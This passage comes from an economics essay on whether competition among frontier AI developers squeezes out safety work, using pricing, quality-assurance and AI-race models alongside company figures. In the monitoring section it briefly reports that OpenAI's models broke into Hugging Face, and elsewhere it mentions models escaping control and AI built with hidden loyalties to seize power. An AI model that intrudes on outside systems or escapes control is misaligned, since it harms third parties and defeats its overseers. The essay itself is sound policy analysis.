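If *a* is $40, *b* is $10 and *q* is in millions of hours, the Cournot price is $20. Each developer builds capacity for 10 million hours, sells all of it for $200 million and makes a profit of $100 million. It would gain nothing by cutting its price, because it has no more hours to sell. If it charged $21, it would sell 9 million hours and take in only $189 million. If it had built capacity for 11 million hours, the price would have fallen to $19, and its revenue would have risen by $9 million but its costs by $10 million. Each developer can therefore pay for some safety work that no customer notices and still make a profit.

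Many real firms can exceed their planned capacity by paying extra. In the example, if a developer could rent more compute at short notice for $25 an hour, undercutting would lose money and the price would stay at $20. If the rent were $15, undercutting would be profitable until the price fell to $15. The market therefore comes closer to Bertrand's result as extra compute gets cheaper.

Kreps and Scheinkman thought it "witless to argue in the abstract" about which model is correct, since the answer depends on the industry. Frontier AI seems to lie between the two. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that when a data centre is late, Anthropic has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer compute elsewhere. It bought a lot of such compute in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that the top labs don't use much of the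 world's AI compute, so a developer that needs more quickly can usually find it. Epoch AI adds that the labs' share could become much larger within a few years. They would then find it harder to expand by outbidding other chip users, and the market would be closer to the model with fixed capacity.

Open-weight models, however, increase price competition. Any company with chips can offer the same downloaded model, which is about as close as AI gets to the identical products in Bertrand's model. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes cheaper Chinese open-weight models as eroding the commercial edge of the big American labs. Those labs can still charge more as long as their models are noticeably better.

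### Prices and margins

In 2024 the market resembled Bertrand's model of price competition. Korinek and Vipra found that within 20 months of GPT-4's release, OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92%. Its models had also improved, so the price of a given level of capability fell by even more. Many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

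So far, the race to build better models has taken far more of Anthropic's margin than price cuts have. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion, and it spent $2.4 billion on compute to run its models for customers (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). That is nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of such compute, so its prices were far above running cost. Yet its operating profit, adjusted for share-based pay and some other non-cash charges, was only 10% of revenue, mostly because of spending on compute for research and future models.

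Nolan reports that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts still reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher. The table combines her figures with the compute shares in Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026).

| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
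|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure, as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Operating profit or loss | +$974 million | −$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's operating loss came mainly from $5 billion of short-term compute and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The quarter is therefore better evidence of scarce compute than of a price war.

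One company's accounts aren't enough to show whether price competition squeezes out safety spending across the industry, and list prices add little evidence. Large customers negotiate discounts, and a model with a low price per token can be expensive to use if it needs more tokens to finish a task.

### Paying for quality that customers can't see

Low prices can also weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. Customers can't watch it test a model, so it can save money by testing less and hoping nobody finds out. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) argues that if no court enforces a firm's promises, the firm will cheat like this unless it earns more than its costs on each sale and so has something to lose when customers leave.

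Let *c*_H be the cost of a high-quality product and *c*_L the cost of a low-quality one that looks the same. Customers discover cheating after one period, tell each other and never buy from the firm again. The interest rate over that period is *r*. At a price of *p*, an honest firm earns *p* − *c*_H every period, which is worth (*p* − *c*_H)/*r* today. A cheat earns *p* − *c*_L once, which is worth (*p* − *c*_L)/(1 + *r*). If the cost per unit is the same at any scale, honesty pays as long as

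*p* ≥ *c*_H + *r*(*c*_H − *c*_L).

Suppose a year of access to a properly tested model costs the developer $10 to supply, a poorly tested one costs $8, and interest is 10% a year. If customers discover cheating after a year, the price has to be at least $10.20 for honesty to be as profitable as cheating. At that price, an honest developer earns 20 cents a year indefinitely, which is worth $2 today. A developer that passes off a poorly tested model as properly tested earns $2.20 once, at the end of the first year, which is also worth $2 today.

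At a price of $10, an honest developer would earn nothing, so cheating would be the only way to make money. Customers who understood this would expect poor testing and refuse to pay more than $8. Competition that drives the price down to cost can therefore eliminate safety that customers would have paid for.

The required price depends on how long cheating stays hidden and how much future business the firm expects. In the last three rows of the table, customers discover cheating after one year.

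| Situation | Lowest price at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| Customers discover cheating after 1 year | $10.20 |
| Customers discover cheating after 5 years | $11.22 |
| Customers discover cheating after 20 years | $21.45 |
| The firm has a 90% chance each year of surviving to the next | $10.44 |
| The firm has a 50% chance each year of surviving to the next | $12.40 |
| The firm's sales grow by 5% a year | $10.10 |

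The biggest problem for AI is how long customers take to notice that a developer has cut corners on safety. They soon notice if a coding agent deletes files, but they might never notice that a developer skipped its tests for a failure that happens once in ten million tasks, because a newer model could replace the faulty one first. If customers never find out, no price is high enough to make running the tests more profitable than skipping them.

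The table shows that the price can be lower in a stable or growing market. A race that ends on a known date would be much worse. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm has no reason to supply high quality in its last period, so customers won't pay for it then. That gives the firm no reason to supply it in the period before, and so on back to the start. If nobody knows when the last period will come, a high enough price can still keep firms honest.

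A developer that runs at an operating loss can still have something to lose if its customers leave. In Klein and Leffler's model, new firms enter or existing ones spend more until nobody makes an economic profit, but the price stays above the costs that a firm could recover if its customers left. The difference pays for investments that would lose their value, such as a brand or a machine that no one else wants. A trained model is a similar investment, because the developer has already paid for it and it is worth much less if customers no longer trust it.

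Long-term contracts can have the same effect. Tully reports that 70% of the $630 billion in Anthropic's seven largest compute deals is non-cancellable, so Anthropic would still owe that money if its customers left. While compute is scarce, it could probably reduce the loss by renting the capacity to someone else.

All of this protects only customers. A higher price would give the developer more money to prevent harm to outsiders but no commercial motive to do so.

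The developer's profit matters for safety if the developer also cares about outsiders. Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15% in the third quarter came to about $2.5 billion, and it could have spent some of that on precautions that earn nothing. In Bertrand's market it couldn't have done that for long, whatever its managers wanted. It is less clear whether Anthropic wants to spend the money this way. Mowshowitz thinks its prospectus plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety, though a company selling shares has an obvious reason to do that.

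### What safety work costs when compute is scarce

Safety researchers, customers and the researchers building the next model all need chips. The true cost of using an hour of compute for safety is therefore what the developer would have earned by using it for something else, which economists call the opportunity cost.

In the earlier example, each developer had 10 million hours of capacity and sold them at $20. If one of them moves a million hours from customers to safety tests, it sells 9 million at $21 and loses $11 million of revenue, roughly what those million hours of capacity cost. Now suppose demand jumps before anyone can build more capacity, so that *a* is $50 instead of $40. The price rises to $30, and the same tests reduce the developer's revenue by $21 million, from $300 million to $279 million, although the chips cost the same as before.

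Scarce compute raises developers' profits, which can fund safety work, but it also makes that work more expensive if it needs a lot of compute. If a developer can rent extra compute at short notice, using its own compute for safety never costs it more than the rent. This limit protects safety work less when every developer is looking for extra compute at once.

According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, so it loses revenue as soon as it serves them less. For each dollar of compute it withdrew from customers, it would lose less than the average of nearly $7 in revenue, because it could turn away its least profitable work first and the smaller supply would let it charge more for the rest.

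A developer can instead take the compute from capability research, a choice that *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models formally. This doesn't necessarily sacrifice less profit. A company that seeks only profit will already have divided its compute so that the last hour spent on research is worth as much as the last hour spent serving customers. If it takes an hour from research, it loses the profit later, through a weaker or delayed model.

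### What developers report spending

The best figure for a safety budget covers one company for one week. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports the company's estimate that safety work took 6% of its research compute during July 13–20, 2026. Tully's figures imply that all of Anthropic's compute in the first half of the year cost at most about $10.3 billion, of which $2.4 billion was spent serving customers. If safety work took 6% of the rest over those six months, it used less than $500 million of compute, or about 3% of revenue at most.

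The estimate is Anthropic's own, and a different definition of safety work could change it a lot. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that all AI companies disclose how they use their compute and have an independent auditor check it. Its sample disclosure, which uses invented numbers, has a separate line for classifiers that screen for misuse. A figure for research compute might not include that kind of safety spending.

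*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI introduced in August, after its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, in July. The system monitors only the riskiest work and, according to OpenAI, adds about 20% to that work's compute cost. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic said it had no need to slow down.

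Comparable figures for safety staff don't seem to be public, and the evidence on testing time is even weaker. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki page, says that outside experts typically get 15 to 30 days to look for dangerous behaviour and that this may be too short, but it doesn't show whether the time has been shrinking. Without a consistent record of when tests began and ended, the common claim that competition has cut testing from months to weeks remains anecdotal.

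### Is safety too cheap to squeeze out?

The reported figures suggest that developers can afford safety research despite price competition. If safety research uses compute worth about 3% of revenue, a developer could double it and still make an adjusted profit. By the estimate above, Anthropic gave up more through price cuts and discounts in one quarter than it spent on safety compute in half a year. Some safety work also improves the product. A model that follows instructions reliably is more useful, and a hospital or bank may refuse to buy one that isn't secure.

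But we would also expect a small safety budget if competition had squeezed it. The 6% figure is what Anthropic chose to spend, which could be well below what it needs to spend to make its models safe. Some precautions are much more expensive. Adding 20% to all of Anthropic's research compute in the first half of 2026 could have cost as much as $1.6 billion, enough to wipe out its adjusted operating profit. OpenAI's monitoring covers far less than all of its research compute, but more of a developer's work will become risky as its models improve.

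Delaying a release can also be expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was about $5.7 billion a month. If a new model would raise that by 10%, a one-month delay would cost about $570 million in sales, more than the half-year of safety compute. The loss would be larger if customers switched to a rival in the meantime and stayed.

The claim that safety improves the product is most convincing for failures that customers experience themselves. Under pressure to cut costs, a developer that cares only about profit will keep working to prevent those failures, but will spend less on testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, since most customers would never notice if it skipped those tests.

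## Do fewer developers make a safer race?

A developer that delays a model by a month may lose more than that month's sales, because a rival could take the lead in the meantime. This seems more likely when there are more rivals, so a market with fewer developers might be slower and safer. Economists and philosophers have explored this idea in mathematical models. In these models, competing developers generally take more risks than a single developer would, but results differ on whether a third or fourth competitor adds to the risk.

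### Skipping precautions to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

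Each team values building a working AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and nobody knows how capable any of them is, their own included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

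*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 75% for four. A team with more rivals wins less often, so it has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster depends on the gap between the best two. A leader that is far ahead can take precautions without being overtaken. With more teams, the gap is usually smaller, and the chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

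Armstrong and his co-authors found one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than skipping precautions, extra teams make the race safer. Only weak teams skip precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *e* at 1 and μ at 10, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Armstrong and his co-authors still recommend encouraging teams to merge, since splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

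In this model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Neither assumption seems true of frontier AI, where several developers sell models at once and different developers lead at different times. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that a race is more dangerous when its safety depends more on the loser.

### Racing towards an expected loss

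*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds a limit on resources. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI leads to "doom". If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

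Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if AGI is built. As an invented example, suppose AGI that goes well is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 200 if there is doom, and all firms are equally likely to win. Two firms race fairly carefully, so the risk of doom is 10%, and each expects to gain 25 (half of 90, minus 20). Six firms race harder, so the risk is 40%, and each expects to lose 70 (a sixth of 60, minus 80). At that risk, even a firm that was certain to win would expect to lose 20.

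All six would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quit alone would still expect to lose about 80, because the other five would carry on. Dziuda also argues, in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), that doom would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) argues that the race to AGI will stop only if developers bear the cost of ruin themselves, and calculates how much liability that would take. But a developer can't pay more than it owns, so liability alone is unlikely to be enough.

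Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical size, and more dangerous if it is above. One explanation is that more resources shorten the delay caused by moving spending from speed to safety. If AGI is ten years away and the firms move a tenth of their spending on speed into safety, AGI arrives about a year later. If they had twice the resources and AGI were only five years away, the same shift would delay it by about half a year.

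In a race below the critical size, firms look forward to AGI, so the delay that safety causes is a drawback. Richer firms are delayed less, so they can be more careful. Above the critical size, firms expect AGI to hurt them, and the delay becomes a benefit. Richer firms get less of this benefit because safety delays them less, so they put more into speed.

A cap on compute could therefore backfire in a market with very few developers and help in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a role for a cautious public AI project. Nobody knows the critical number for frontier AI, so it is hard to say whether a market of four or five developers is above or below it.

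### The cost of one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) calculates how much a month of delay must improve safety before a developer accepts it. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys every developer's business.

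Gan measures danger by the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1% a month for a year totals 0.12, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe in that year.

Delay lowers the total hazard by giving safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but raises it by keeping dangerous models in use for longer. Let *V* be the net amount by which the industry's total hazard falls if every developer takes one more month.

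Now suppose there are *N* equal developers and only one slows down. Its models account for 1/*N* of the hazard, so the total hazard falls by only *V*/*N*. For small changes, the expected value of its business rises by the same fraction, because the business is more likely to survive.

Against this gain, the developer has to set two costs. First, its profits arrive a month later, which reduces their value by a fraction *r*, the monthly discount rate. Second, it is less likely to win the prize, which here means commercial leadership. The contest sensitivity, *k*, measures how much a head start matters. In an even race, each developer has a 1/*N* chance of winning, and a month's delay lowers it by

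*k*(*N* − 1)/*N*².

How much that hurts depends on how valuable the prize is. Let Π be the value of the prize and *B* the value that each developer keeps without it, as long as there is no catastrophe. The prize's share of the industry's total value is then

*p* = Π/(Π + *NB*).

Losing some of its chance at the prize costs the developer a fraction *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N* of its expected value. It accepts the delay if the gain in safety is at least as large as both costs together:

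*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. In the term *Nr*, one *r* is ordinary impatience. The remaining (*N* − 1)*r* arises because each developer counts only 1/*N* of the hazard that its own speed adds, since the rest of the expected loss falls on its rivals' businesses. The last term, *k*(*N* − 1)*p*, comes from the contest for the prize.

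A rule that slowed every developer by a month would lower the hazard by the full *V* and leave everyone's odds unchanged. The developers as a group would therefore accept the delay whenever *V* is at least *r*.

The table uses Gan's example, in which *r* is 0.25% a month, *k* is 0.075 and the prize is worth three times *B*. That makes *p* equal to 0.6 for two developers, 0.5 for three and 0.43 for four.

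| | Two developers | Three | Four | Three under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience (% a month) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uncounted hazard (% a month) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | – |
| Contest (% a month) | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.6 | – |
| Hurdle (% a month) | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.6 | 0.25 |
| Compute spent on capability research | 11% | 50% | 95% | 0.06% |
| Length of takeoff (months) | 27.7 | 18 | 14.6 | 69 |
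| Chance of catastrophe | 53% | 75% | 81% | 6% |

A hurdle of 8.3% means three racing developers accept another month only if it would lower the total hazard by at least 0.083. A reduction of that size would raise a 25% chance of survival to about 27%. Four developers spend all their compute on capability research except the 5% reserved for safety.

Going from four developers to three lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, while going from three to two lowers it by 22. A single developer would have a hurdle of just *r*, so it would go as slowly as three developers under a common rule.

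### How far to trust the numbers

The common rule in the table is close to a ban on capability research. It allows 0.06% of compute for nearly six years, and the takeoff finishes only because compute doubles every six months. Gan also considers rules that delay the end of takeoff by at most a year. The best of these allows 7.7% of compute for research and lowers the risk from 75% to 47%. This limit seems a better guide to what a government might do.

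The 18 months and the 75% are judgments rather than measurements, and come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose *k* so that three racing developers would spend 50% of their compute on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers to race that fast, but it can't be evidence that real developers would.

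It is also hard to say how much of the risk comes from the contest. Removing the contest would cut the risk for three developers from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. But if each developer first counted all the hazard from its own research, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would close only another 39% of the original gap. The contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other, so fixing either one greatly reduces the risk.

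A less dangerous takeoff makes racing less harmful. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the hurdle for three developers falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. A common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main example. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the share of the gap explained by the contest falls from 65% to 44%.

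If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of *k* makes 50% research an equilibrium. A shorter takeoff packs the same risk into fewer months, so each month of exposure is more dangerous, which makes delay worth less. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, so a takeoff this short is plausible. If *k* stays at 0.075, developers in a takeoff of 12 months or less race at the 95% limit.

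The fit also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and uncounted hazard are then enough to push developers past 50% research, even with no prize. If safety researchers learned nothing from extra time, delay would only prolong the danger, so developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

These failures cast more doubt on particular estimates of how much competition speeds up development than on the claim that it does, so racing could still be harmful.

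### Slowing down alone

If one of three developers cuts its capability research to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to all three. A milder cut achieves a similar share. If one developer cuts its research to 10%, it achieves 30% of the gain from holding all three to 10%.

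UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, in which a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the prize and on the number of developers. If one developer slows a little in an even race, its rivals slow down when

Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2)

and speed up when Π/*B* is smaller. With two developers the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows a little. With four, the prize has to be worth more than eight times what each developer keeps without it. Voluntary restraint may therefore work better in a smaller market, even before the developers start watching and responding to each other over time.

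Safety audits don't change the incentive to race. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer still gains just as much from arriving early.

The audits could still lead developers to devote more compute to safety research. If all three raised it from 5% to 25% of their compute, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none to serve customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. Audits are a poor substitute for such a rule, but on these figures they could do about as much good as going from three developers to two. The model leaves out the direct benefit of an auditor noticing a dangerous AI system,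 so it may understate the value of audits.

### Does every new developer add danger?

The table assumes that the total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of developers, so adding a fourth only makes each responsible for a smaller share. This isolates the effect on incentives, but it seems unrealistic if each developer trains its own models and any of those models could escape control.

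Gan therefore also fixes the hazard per developer, so each developer counts the same hazard however many rivals it has, and the hurdle no longer keeps rising. With the earlier figures, Gan's formula gives 7.5% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, each new developer makes the others race slightly less hard. The total risk still rises from one developer to five in Gan's calculations, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

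*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) concludes that two rivals are the worst case and that adding more makes the outcome safer, though Polborn later co-wrote the model in which fragmentation increases risk.

In the earlier model, each developer decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the developer's chance of winning, but beyond some unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the most reckless developer's choice. A single developer has nobody to beat, so it takes no risk. A small advantage often decides the winner between two developers but rarely among ten, so each of the ten has less to gain from recklessness. The loss from a catastrophe hardly shrinks, because a developer that is destroyed loses everything no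 matter how many others are destroyed too.

Suppose the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe, and the contest strongly favours the most powerful technology (Polborn's contest parameter, α, is 30). If risk rises in proportion to recklessness, the formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players, 39% with three, 35% with four and 21% with ten. These figures are for the safest equilibrium, but there is always another in which everyone is as reckless as possible, because one player's caution would not prevent the catastrophe.

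Polborn's result and Gan's version with a fixed hazard per developer are closer than they look. Let *R* be the value of the prize divided by the value of surviving without it. In both models, the contest's push towards recklessness is proportional to

*R*(*N* − 1)/(*N*² + *NR*).

This is largest for two developers if *R* is 0.1, as in the example from Polborn, and for three if *R* is 3, as in Gan's. So the disagreement about the most dangerous number of rivals is due to the different values of the prize.

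They also differ on whether risks add up. Polborn assumes the same threshold for everyone, so four equally reckless developers are no more dangerous than one. That fits a danger inherent in the technology, such as a level of capability beyond which any AI system would escape control. Gan assumes that risks do add up, which fits accidents that depend on the developer, such as a botched training run. If that kind of accident is the main worry, a fourth developer adds risk even if it doesn't make the others less careful.

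Merging two developers is different from removing one. In Gan's model, each developer brings its own compute, so removing one also removes its chips. A merged company would keep both partners' chips and could move faster than either. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors describes a merger better because it keeps the industry's total resources fixed, and its results do favour consolidation.

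### Publishing everything

Gan finds another way to end the race without reducing the number of developers. If every developer published its capability findings immediately and in full, they would all work from the same frontier and nobody could get ahead.

A shared frontier would also remove the uncounted hazard. When frontiers are separate, a developer that speeds up brings only its own arrival closer, but counts only part of the danger. Research on a shared frontier moves everyone's arrival and hazard in the same proportion, so each developer weighs delay as it would under a common rule, and accepts another month of delay whenever *V* is at least *r*. In the three-developer example, average capability research falls to 0.06% of compute.

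In practice, publication would fall well short of this. Gan's value of *k* implies that a developer that published with a three-month lag would still have 25% better odds against a rival in the meantime. Some research would stay private, and foreign rivals could read the rest. Even full publication might not end the contest, because compute and access to customers protect the leading developers more than secret ideas do. A developer that expected to win would also have little reason to give up its lead voluntarily.

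### What a monopoly would cost

A monopoly would end the race more reliably, but it might still push the technology further than the public would want. A monopolist considers the loss of its own business in a catastrophe but ignores most of what everyone else would lose. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that ends both their profits. The firms push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. In several versions of the model, they go only slightly further, provided each can see immediately when the other stops.

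Davidson and Hadshar, in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, consider merging all Western AGI development into a single project. Western developers would no longer race each other, although teams inside the project might. The project would have more money for security and fewer systems to defend, but it would also attract more determined spies. China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up, so the global race could be as intense as before.

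They think the greatest drawback of a single project would be the concentration of power. When there are several developers, each has the expertise to examine the others' systems and a commercial reason to expose misconduct. With only one, a small group could more easily build hidden loyalties into an AI system and use it to seize control of the government. The project would also have less reason to share its best models with the rest of society.

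Safety research might suffer too. Competing developers have some reason to publish safety work to look more responsible than their rivals, and they may try approaches that a single organization would reject. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives another reason to value differences between developers. In its model, two firms decide whether to release an AI product now or test it first, and the first to release gains a larger share of the market. That advantage is valuable only if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, since an unsafe product would have to leave the market anyway.

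Suppose two firms each develop a product with a 50% chance of being safe. If they use unrelated methods, both products are safe 25% of the time. If they use the same method, both are safe 50% of the time, so a head start is twice as likely to matter. Firms with similar technology are therefore more likely to release too early. When tests are unreliable, they may also release too late, because each waits for the other to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe.

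Davidson and Hadshar guess that a single project would do more harm than good, but stress that this is very uncertain. They would be more favourable if a single project were the only way to keep models secure, or if governments proved unable to restrain competing developers. They also put the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, below 10%. Someone who believed Gan's estimate of 75% would have a much stronger reason to accept the concentration of power.

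Merging four developers into three would keep most of the benefits of having several, but in Gan's example even removing one altogether lowers the risk by only 6 points. A shared rule on speed would slow three developers to the pace of a monopoly, while leaving them separate enough to check each other's work. But each would gain by secretly breaking the rule, so it would help only if the others could detect cheating and respond in time.

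## Can rivals hold back without an agreement?

Frontier developers compete anew with each model release, so each can base its next decision on what its rivals did last time. They can therefore punish cheating even without a common rule. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms hold back only because they fear how their rivals would react. They usually study it as a way to keep prices high at customers' expense, but the same fear could lead developers to slow down when their models become dangerous. Gan found that a developer slowing alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, but in Gan's model each developer picks its pace once and can't respond to the others.

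### How firms keep prices high

Suppose three equal firms sell the same product at a high price and together make a profit of $12 billion a quarter, or $4 billion each. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole $12 billion until its rivals respond. If they respond a quarter later by permanently cutting their prices to cost, no firm makes a profit from then on. Cooperating until someone cheats, and never again afterwards, is called a grim trigger strategy.

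The threat works if the firms care enough about the future. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a dollar of profit next quarter is worth today, allowing for interest and for the chance that the market won't last. A firm that keeps its price high earns 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + …, which adds up to 4/(1 − δ) billion dollars. A firm that cheats earns $12 billion once. These amounts are equal when δ is 2/3. With *N* equal firms, the high price can last if

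δ ≥ 1 − 1/*N*.

Holding back requires a discount factor of at least one half with two firms, two thirds with three, three quarters with four and four fifths with five. The threshold rises because, with more firms, each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by no longer holding back.

A dollar next quarter is normally worth more than 95 cents today, so even five firms would pass this test easily. But if rivals take *k* quarters to notice a price cut, the firm that made it collects the whole market's profit for *k* quarters, and δ^*k* has to be at least 1 − 1/*N*. At a δ of 0.95, three firms can tolerate a delay of up to seven quarters, but five firms only up to four.

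Tacit collusion is also harder for unequal firms, because a firm with a small share gives up little by starting a price war. A firm with share *s* holds back only when δ is at least 1 − *s*. Based on Menlo Ventures' figures for business spending on models, that threshold is 0.45 for Anthropic and 0.91 for Google, assuming either had the compute to serve the whole market. A newcomer has no share to protect, so collusion rarely lasts where entry is easy.

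Restraint without an agreement unravels if everyone knows when the last round will be, as does the promise of good quality in Klein and Leffler's model. Even an uncertain ending weakens the threat of retaliation. If developers thought there was a 40% chance each year that one of them would win the race for good, a dollar of next year's profit would be worth less than 60 cents to them. That is too little to keep three firms from cheating if they need a year to notice it.

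Meeting all these conditions makes collusion possible but doesn't guarantee it. Pricing at cost every quarter is also an equilibrium, because no firm gains by raising its price alone.

### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to two firms developing a dangerous technology. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g*, slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk rises or stays the same as the firms move further past the threshold.

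Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means moving along the threshold. A firm with capability *A*ᵢ, facing a rival with capability *A*ⱼ, earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ).

Here α is the return on the firm's own capability and β is the damage from its rival's. In the main example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5. If one unit of time is ten years, a firm that races raises its own profit by about 20% a year and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Each firm's profit grows by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both pace.

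Slowing down together therefore costs each firm 5% of growth a year. It is worth doing if racing would carry a hazard of at least 5% a year. But a leader that slows down alone gives up 10% a year, half of the 20% that its own progress would bring, and its rival doesn't slow down to make up for part of the loss. It will do this only if the hazard is above 10%. In general, the cutoffs are

(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α,

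or 0.5 and 1.0 in the model's own units. Because the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh compare these cutoffs with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally profitable.

The table shows what each course is worth to a firm, in years of its current profit, if both firms start on the threshold and discount the future at 30% a year.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | What can last |
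|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (3% a year) | 4.3 | 4.0 | Only racing |
| 0.9 (9% a year) | 3.4 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 (12% a year) | 3.1 | 4.0 | Only pacing |

At 3%, the firms would race even if they could sign a binding contract to pace, because racing earns both of them more. Threats don't help either. The worst a firm can do to a rival that speeds up is to race as well, and the rival would be happy with that. (Fudenberg and Koh rule out every outcome except permanent racing only if the discount rate and the hazard add up to more than 50% a year in this example. Below that, they show that permanent pacing can't last, but not that nothing else can.)

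The cutoffs rise with the money at stake. If capability mattered three times as much to both firms' profits, pacing would become possible only at a hazard of 15% a year. Faster safety research lowers the cutoffs, because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth. With *g* at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4% a year.

### What the threat of a race can do

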